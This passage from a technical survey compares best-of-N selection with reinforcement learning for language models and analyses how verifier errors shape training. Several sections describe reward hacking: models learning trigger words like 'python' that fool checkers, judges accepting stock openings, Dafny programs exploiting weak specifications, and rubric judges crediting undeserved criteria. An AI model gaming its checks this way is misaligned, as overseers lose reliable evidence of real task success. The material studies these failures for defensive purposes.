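The random pick leaves the relative probabilities among the correct answers unchanged, and likewise among the wrong answers. Optimal training under a KL penalty does the same, and it multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). So if selection and training reach the same success rate on a problem, each possible answer has the same probability under both.

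At p = 0.2, best-of-4 succeeds 59% of the time. That raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.44, a factor of about 5.8, which training matches when 1/β is about 1.75. The match breaks down at other success rates:

| Base success rate | Best-of-4 | Training with 1/β = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.98 |

Best-of-N multiplies the odds of success by about N when successes are rare and by far more when they are common. At p = 0.9, best-of-4 multiplies the odds by over 1,000, because four failures in a row are very unlikely. Training multiplies the odds by the same factor for every problem, so in theory it raises them more than best-of-4 does on hard problems and less on easy ones.

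### How far selection moves from the base model

The answers that best-of-N submits also have a KL divergence from the base model. Papers usually give it as

log N − (N − 1)/N

using the natural logarithm. This is 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.6 for N = 100. To derive it, let u be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, its density is N × u^(N − 1), which is also the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N over the selected answers.

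Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its derivation assumes that no two answers share a score and that the same answer never appears twice among the N. The formula is therefore accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N increases, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true divergence stays below log 2, or about 0.69.

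Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula works well for a reward model that gives each one a different score. A correctness check gives only two scores, so it resembles the counterexample, and the formula overstates how far selection moves from the base model. At p = 0.2, the formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for best-of-4, but the true value is 0.36. The true divergence can never exceed log(1/0.2), or 1.61, however many answers are sampled.

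Beirami and colleagues also showed that the win rate, which is how often the selected answer outscores a new answer from the base model, is at most N/(N + 1), or 80% for best-of-4.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

A developer can avoid drawing N answers at every use by training the model so that its single answers follow the best-of-N distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that this distribution is essentially what RLHF would produce after a particular transformation of the reward, and that it gives the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

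Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give the matching reward and penalty explicitly. The reward is log u, the logarithm of the share of base-model answers that score no higher, apart from a small correction for repeated answers. The penalty strength is β = 1/(N − 1). The reweighting formula then multiplies each answer's probability by u^(N − 1), just as best-of-N does. With N = 4, the best answer gains eight times as much as the median one. (Here β is 1/3, whereas the earlier example needed 0.57, because that example used a 0/1 reward.)

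This reward mostly trains the model to avoid bad answers, because it rises by 1.6 from the 10th percentile to the median but by only 0.7 from the median to the top. It also depends only on how answers rank, so a reward model that greatly overrates an answer does no more harm than one that narrowly ranks it first. Sessa and colleagues suspect that both features make reward hacking less likely, but they did not prove it.

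One way to train a model towards the best-of-N distribution is to sample N answers from the base model and fine-tune on the best. This teaches the model to cover every answer that best-of-N might select, but it can spread probability too widely. Another way is to use policy gradients on the model's current answers, which concentrates probability on the answers best-of-N is most likely to select but can reduce variety. BOND combines the two. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8, an equal mix brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution in both directions of the KL divergence, while each method alone did well in only one. According to Sessa and colleagues, BoNBoN combines fine-tuning on the best answers with DPO on pairs of the best and worst answers.

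This training takes a lot of computation when N is large, so Sessa and colleagues repeat it with a small N. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-2, applying best-of-2 to that model is equivalent to applying best-of-4 to the original. With a perfect check and perfect imitation, a success rate of 0.2 becomes 0.36 after one round, 0.59 after two and 0.83 after three. Ten rounds would match best-of-1,024 from the original model.

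Google used a version of BOND to train several of its open Gemma models. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, this version earned more reward for a given KL divergence than ordinary policy-gradient training did at any of four penalty strengths. The reward came from a model of human preferences in conversation, so this result is about producing answers that people like, which need not be correct.

### Where the equivalence ends

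The equivalence applies to one problem at a time and assumes that training has reached its optimum on that problem. Selection can be applied directly to a new problem by sampling answers and checking them, but training helps only if what the model learned from practice problems carries over.

Suppose training raises the success rate on practice problems from 0.2 to 0.59, but only to 0.4 on new problems of the same kind. With a perfect check, best-of-4 from the untrained model still reaches 0.59 on the new problems, and best-of-4 from the trained model reaches 0.87. A developer who can check answers at the time of use can therefore benefit from both training and selection.

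Often there is no such check. A user's new mathematics question has no answer key, unlike the practice problems used in training. A model trained with the key can then give the user a single answer, whereas selection has to rely on a vote or an imperfect verifier, which limits how often it can succeed. However, a proof checker works on new problems as well as old ones, so selection can use it wherever the problem has a formal statement.

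Selection also avoids training's side effects on other questions, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Copying successes compared with using the check

A developer could use a check only to collect correct solutions and then train a model to imitate them. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, this imitation uses data less efficiently than learning from both correct and incorrect answers labeled as such.

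In their setting, a model has a budget of H tokens and earns a reward for every token left after it first reaches a correct solution. If H = 1,000, a model that finds the solution after 300 tokens earns about 700, and one that never finds it earns nothing. Their theorem compares two kinds of method, each with n examples:

- Verifier-free methods imitate n correct solutions from an expert and see no rewards. The expert must be fairly close to the base model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning belongs here, even though a check selected its examples.
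- Verifier-based methods see n of the base model's own answers, right and wrong, with their rewards. The method in the proof uses these to find verifiers that fit the data, then trains a policy to do well under the least favourable of them.

The theorem requires two properties of the base model. The first is heterogeneity, meaning that its solutions to the same problem vary widely in how many tokens they need. A model trained by imitation then has to reproduce short and long solutions alike, with no reward favouring the short ones. The second is anti-concentration, meaning that the base model has a reasonable chance of producing an answer noticeably better than its average. Otherwise, a verifier would find few better answers.

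Under these conditions, a verifier-free method can fall short of the best expert by an amount proportional to H/√n, while the verifier-based method's shortfall is at most proportional to H/n. Quadrupling the data halves the first shortfall and cuts the second to a quarter. If n grows in proportion to H, the first grows as √H while the second stays roughly constant. The verifier-free result is a worst case. Any such method does this badly for some expert and reward, but it may do much better on a particular task.

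Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task that required a small GPT-2 model to include a hidden five-token sequence somewhere in its output. As the token budget grew, imitation fell further behind the expert, while reinforcement learning with a trained verifier nearly matched the expert until the budget became very large. When they made the base model's answers less varied, imitation did better than reinforcement learning, mainly because the verifier became less accurate.

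They then used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH. For imitation, they joined several wrong attempts to a correct one to teach the model to keep revising its work. Best-of-N with a trained verifier used inference computation about eight times as efficiently as imitation, and training data about six times as efficiently. Imitation again did better on problems whose solutions varied little.

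The MATH experiment is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than for selection. Setlur and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on MATH because of the cost. They used best-of-N instead, which they argue resembles the first few rounds of reinforcement learning. The comparison also changed two things at once, since best-of-N made separate attempts while the imitating model revised its work within a single answer.

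*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, a different theoretical comparison by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, favours fine-tuning. For models that generate strings of bits, it found that fine-tuning on good outputs beats best-of-N with a trained reward model if the learning problem is realizable, which roughly means that the models being trained can represent the target exactly. In that case, fine-tuning copes better with long outputs. Neither result settles which method is better in general.

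### When the model checks its own answers

The methods so far rely on an outside source of correctness labels or preferences. A model can also judge its own answers, which helps if it recognises correct answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this helps with the generation–verification gap, which is the average score of the model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by its own verdicts, minus the average score before.

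Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.2, and accepts 60% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A third of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 0.33 − 0.20, or about 0.13. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would gain nothing. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible. In this example, the relative gap is 0.13/0.8, or about 0.17.

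They measured the gap on GSM8K and MATH for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per problem and one self-assessment of each. The smallest models solved some of the problems but had no positive gap with almost all methods of checking. When the models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training computation. Asking for a one-word verdict was less reliable, and sometimes gave no positive gap even for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

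Repeating the process soon stopped helping. Song and colleagues trained models on the answers the models had accepted, then had them judge new ones. The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds for both large and small models. The answers also became less varied, so the models had less to choose from in the next round.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how such a gap arises for factual questions. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. The gap usually closed with enough training, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them.

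After training on an updated fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The training data never stated that the old answer was wrong. A model trained this way could approve an outdated answer during selection.

Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial models. For basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the same rates applied to its own answers, keeping only those it accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 50% to 87%. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model is more likely to accept its own mistakes. This difference may help explain why most of the models Song and colleagues tested could not improve on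 information-retrieval tasks by judging their own answers. For lottery numbers, which few texts mention, GPT 5.4 never became reliable at both tasks, and more reasoning did not close the gap.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. The rating, or self-reward, might be the model's assessment of an answer, a measure of its confidence, or the log-probability of the text.

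Sharpening cannot add information that the model lacks, but it can make the information it already has easier to retrieve. It is easy to compute the probability of a given answer, but it can be extremely hard to find the most probable answer among all possible texts. Sharpening by training does much of that search in advance.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to train a model to give the answer that selection would have chosen. The first is to sample several answers, keep the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tune the model on it. They prove that this works if the base model gives enough probability to its highest-rated answers. The second is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which can sometimes succeed without that condition if it deliberately explores unusual answers.

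Sharpening improves correctness only if highly rated answers are more often right. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable. This was often more accurate than a single answer at temperature zero, and fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also raised accuracy. But when Wang and colleagues weighted votes by probability, they found that it is not always a useful guide.

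### Sampling from a sharpened model without training

If the self-reward is the log-probability of an answer, the reweighting formula multiplies the answer's probability π(y) by e^(log π(y)/β). The result is proportional to

π(y)^α, with α = 1 + 1/β

This is called a power distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from it directly without changing the base model's weights.

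Low-temperature sampling sharpens the choice of each token separately, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains, while the power distribution sharpens the choice of whole answers. Suppose a model begins with "First" 60% of the time and then chooses equally among six solutions, so that each has an overall probability of 0.1. The other 40% of the time, it begins with "Let" and always continues with the same solution. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling begins with "First" 84% of the time. The power distribution begins with "Let" 98% of the time, because the single solution that follows is four times as probable as any of the others. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes the power distribution as favouring tokens whose continuations concentrate on a few likely outcomes.

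Computing the power distribution exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes part of an answer, then repeatedly rewrites the text from some earlier point onwards. The software randomly keeps or discards each new version, with odds that depend on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. On MATH-500, this took about 8.8 times the computation of ordinary sampling.

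Karan and Du report that one answer produced this way was about as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. A later test on a harder benchmark was much less encouraging. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with α = 4:

| Method | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) |
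|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | 13.33% | 11.11% |
| Ordinary sampling | 9.58% | 10.00% |
| Power sampling | 13.75% | 10.00% |

Power sampling was no better than temperature zero, apart from a negligible lead on the smaller set. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The repetition may have increased because power sampling favors probable text, and models often give repetitive text a high probability. A base model that rarely solves a problem may also give its wrong solutions a higher probability than its correct ones, in which case sharpening lowers its accuracy.

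### Training on the model's own majority vote

A majority vote can also serve as a self-reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The software treats the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. It takes 32 of the 64 answers and gives a reward of 1 to those that agree with the majority and 0 to the rest.
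4. GRPO updates the model, and the next round takes a new vote.

The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

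On a set of American competition problems called AMC, the smallest model's single answers after training were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its original vote over 16 answers, which would have been impossible if it had only learned to reproduce its original majority answers. Zuo and colleagues explain that as the model improves, its votes supply better labels for the next round. Learning from one question can also help with others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on one benchmark improved on the rest. On MATH-500, training on votes did nearly as well as training on the true answers.

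Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers and present them properly. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right only 25.9% of the time on the easiest MATH-500 problems, less often than on problems of medium difficulty. Its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. The gain on the hardest problems was much smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%. Song and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on self-selected answers can raise scores just by teaching the required format.

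The method improved AIME scores even though the first majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. If the true answer is 5 and the vote picks 7, an answer of 9 earns 0, as it should. Early in training, 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers varied so much.

That figure makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 20% share the same mistake and the other 70% are scattered errors. The shared mistake wins the vote, so it is the only answer rewarded. Even so, 70% of the rewards are correct, because the scattered errors rightly get none. Training on that label with 1/β = 1.75 raises the probability of the shared mistake from 0.2 to 0.59. It makes the scattered errors less likely, but it also halves the probability of the correct answer,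 from 0.1 to 0.05.

Later papers try to prevent this. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an external tool to check answers so that the vote can change. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of answers to one winner discards useful information. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still lack a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable. Stricter voting can help when the samples disagree, but when nearly all of them share the same mistake, correcting it requires information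 from outside the model, such as a tool's result.

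## How accurate the training signal has to be

Selection relies on one judgment of each answer, while training averages over thousands of judgments. An error that firmly limits how well selection works may therefore do little harm to training, and an error that harms training can have little effect on selection. The harm to training depends mostly on whether the model can learn to produce answers that trigger the error.

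Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A verifier that reverses one verdict in ten, whatever the answer looks like, makes random errors. The probability of a systematic error also depends on other features of the question or answer, for example if a verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, call such a false positive exploitable when the model can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

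### How random errors scale the update

With a 0/1 reward, correct answers earn τ on average, the verifier's true-positive rate, and wrong answers earn f, its false-positive rate. The difference is

J = τ − f = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

The average reward over all answers to a problem is f + Jp. Subtracting this baseline gives correct answers an average advantage of J(1 − p) and wrong ones −Jp. With a perfect verifier, these values would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the expected update by J. The update's direction reverses only if J is negative, in which case training makes wrong answers more likely.

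GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and errors change that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J = 0.8. At p = 0.2, the gap is 1.82, compared with 2.5 for a perfect verifier, so the update is about 73% as strong. At p = 0.01, it is only about a quarter as strong, because eleven wrong answers earn the reward for every correct one that does.

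Selection with this verifier is right at most 69% of the time on the problem with p = 0.2, however many answers the model writes. Training doesn't have this limit if the verifier's errors are random. The verifier approves a given arithmetic slip only one time in ten, so over many samples training makes the slip less likely relative to correct solutions. Selection can't average out the errors this way because it uses only one verdict on each answer.

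Rad and colleagues model training as a continuous process in which the success rate p grows at a rate proportional to (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)². If J is above zero, p eventually approaches 1, and a lower J only delays this. False negatives especially slow the last stage. The remaining error rate after t steps shrinks like 1/t² when the verifier accepts every correct answer, but like 1/t when it rejects some of them.

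To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and randomly corrupted the test verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The slower runs did not catch up within the two passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

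With a KL penalty, random errors in the reward lower the final success rate instead of only slowing learning. By the reweighting formula, optimal training then multiplies the odds of success by e^(J/β) instead of e^(1/β). At β = 0.5 and J = 0.8, it raises a success rate of 0.2 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 without errors.

### How much random error models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards on a random share of training questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and correct ones did not. As Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with flips on 40% of the questions, where J is only 0.2. Without flips, it reached 75.9%. Part of the rise may come from learning the expected answer format, which even a very noisy reward can teach. With flips on half the questions, J is zero, and the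 model learned nothing.

Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30% of the questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning when J is 0.4. The theory describes the average update, but variation around that average can also make a real run collapse.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that when all the rewards in a group of eight wrong answers are flipped, they are still equal, so the group still produces no update. If each reward is instead flipped independently with probability 0.1, at least one of the eight flips 57% of the time. When exactly one flips, GRPO gives that wrong answer an advantage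 of +2.65.

The rest of the training setup can also greatly change how much random flips lower scores. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a KL penalty, a fixed training length and no clipping, in which the drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, for which J is zero, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers disagree about whether clipping amplified a useful habit the model already had or the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce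 the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Either way, a gain by a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is accurate.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word. If 1% of the model's answers contain that word, and all of those are wrong, sampling up to four answers until the verifier accepts one gives a correct answer 58% of the time, compared with 59% for a perfect verifier. Even with unlimited attempts, 95% of the submitted answers are correct.

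Training on the same verifier is much riskier. An answer containing the word gets a reward of 1, while the average answer gets 0.21, so the update reinforces using the word as strongly as it reinforces sound reasoning. Using the word also gets the reward on every problem, including those the model cannot solve, so it generalises more easily than mathematical skill does.

Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, and the two base models started with success rates near 0.2. Training ran for up to 500 steps, each using 64 problems with four answers per problem. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new problems.

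| What the verifier does | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Makes no errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
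| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Rewarding a word also changed the rest of the models' answers. When the word was "python", the models wrote code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. "Certainly" usually came at the start of a reasonable solution, so rewarding it did less damage. But once nearly every answer earned the reward, the groups of answers no longer contained differences in reward to learn from, and progress stopped.

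The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well the trained models performed. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted answers to only overestimates or only underestimates, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse. A one-sided range may teach a model to err in that direction.

They also trained 51 models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. The harm depended on how common the phrase was before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, mostly poor ones. Rewarding it produced a model that repeated its prompt over and over and was right 2% of the time. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% of answers, which were also worse than average. That model stopped using the phrase and was right 89% of the time.

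A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" earned the reward half the time, training was almost normal. Answers containing the word earn about 0.5 on average, so once the average reward in a group passes 0.5, the update makes those answers less likely.

Systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

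Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

These errors were artificial and the task was simple, but verifiers with natural flaws have failed in similar ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the judge tended to accept the opening words of a solution. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study they cover, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained on step scores learned to write steps that looked like thinking without solving the problem. One run that also used verified rewards collapsed at training step 365 after the weight on the step scores had been doubled.

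Some systematic errors stay harmless because the model never learns to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with incomplete unit tests in which false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys are a different kind of error because the model cannot change the key. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with the model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of the labels lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

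### Typical errors of real verifiers

Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct mathematics answers and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of equivalent answers.

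Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover a limited number of cases. An automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a faulty fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues. In the same study, tests written by a language model tended to wrongly reject correct fixes, and 61.9% of the repaired tests were defective in this way.

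Language-model judges usually accept too many wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500. The checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was about 0.90. The model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase can also raise a judge's false-positive rate, which averaged 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Some trained scorers instead reject too many correct answers. One accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

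A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can still be a worse reward for training. Egashira and colleagues cite *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules before training, but were easier to exploit and produced worse models. A fixed test can miss this weakness because its answers were not optimised against the verifier, while training rewards the model for wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

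Formal verification prevents errors in checking a proof, but the statement being proved can still be wrong. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. The share of programs that earned the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of these programs exploited weak specifications instead of doing the intended task. After Tan removed vague and vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 31.1% figure is a better guide to what the model learned than the 58.1%, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

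### Optimising one flawed score in two ways

In an early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared selection with reinforcement learning, using the same imperfect reward models for both (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and took the large model's score as the true score.

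With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell, even as the score from the small model kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true score roughly followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model outweigh it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) Both constants differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons did better.

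Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Equal divergences therefore do not mean equal optimisation, and the slower growth of ln d than d in these formulas does not make reinforcement learning safer. Selection is also limited in practice, because even best-of-1,000, which requires a thousand answers for every question, has a divergence of at most 5.9. A training run can keep moving the model further, and the resulting model takes no more compute to use. A KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping training early.

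### Rubrics and their judges

Many medical and scientific questions have no single answer that a program can check. Developers can instead write a rubric listing what a good response should contain, and have a language model decide which criteria the response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. They ran each experiment with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies formed a reference panel that never affected the reward. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, measured against the panel. The strong judge's figures were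 4.8% and 3.2%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, about two thirds of the new credit given by the weak medical judge was undeserved. Often the response met only one part of a two-part criterion, or addressed the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

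Training with the weak judge eventually made the model worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score rose until the end of training.

A second problem remained even with the strong judge, because the rubrics did not fully capture overall quality. The panel preferred the trained medical model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

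About 90% of the rubric weight went to content a response should include, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A longer response can include more of the rewarded content while adding false claims that the rubric barely penalises. Even a judge with J = 1 would then reward the wrong behaviour, because J measures how accurately a verifier applies the criteria, not whether the criteria are right. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting and used a panel of models that may share the judges' blind spots.

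### What the reward has to count

A correctness reward can be perfectly accurate and still encourage guessing. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess that is right 1% of the time gets an average reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" gets 0. A model trained to maximise this reward should therefore never decline to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most widely used benchmarks have this flaw, so that developers who optimise for them favour models that bluff. They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions so that the model can take it into account. If a wrong answer costs λ and declining costs nothing, an answer with probability p of being correct earns

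p − λ(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 4 makes it worthwhile above 80%.

Verifier errors move this threshold. The verifier accepts an answer with probability f + Jp, so a model trained on its verdicts should answer whenever that probability exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The model judge that Cai and colleagues measured had f = 0.336 and J = 0.502. With a penalty of 1, its verdicts would make answering worthwhile above p = 0.33 instead of 0.5. A developer who adds a penalty to discourage guessing may therefore still train the model to guess if the judge is lenient.

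The penalty can also stop a model from learning. At p = 0.2 and λ = 1, attempts average a reward of −0.6, which is lower than the reward for declining, so the update can teach the model to decline before it has learned to solve the problem. Starting with a small penalty and raising it later would reduce this risk.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and include that in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

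reward = r − (c − r)²

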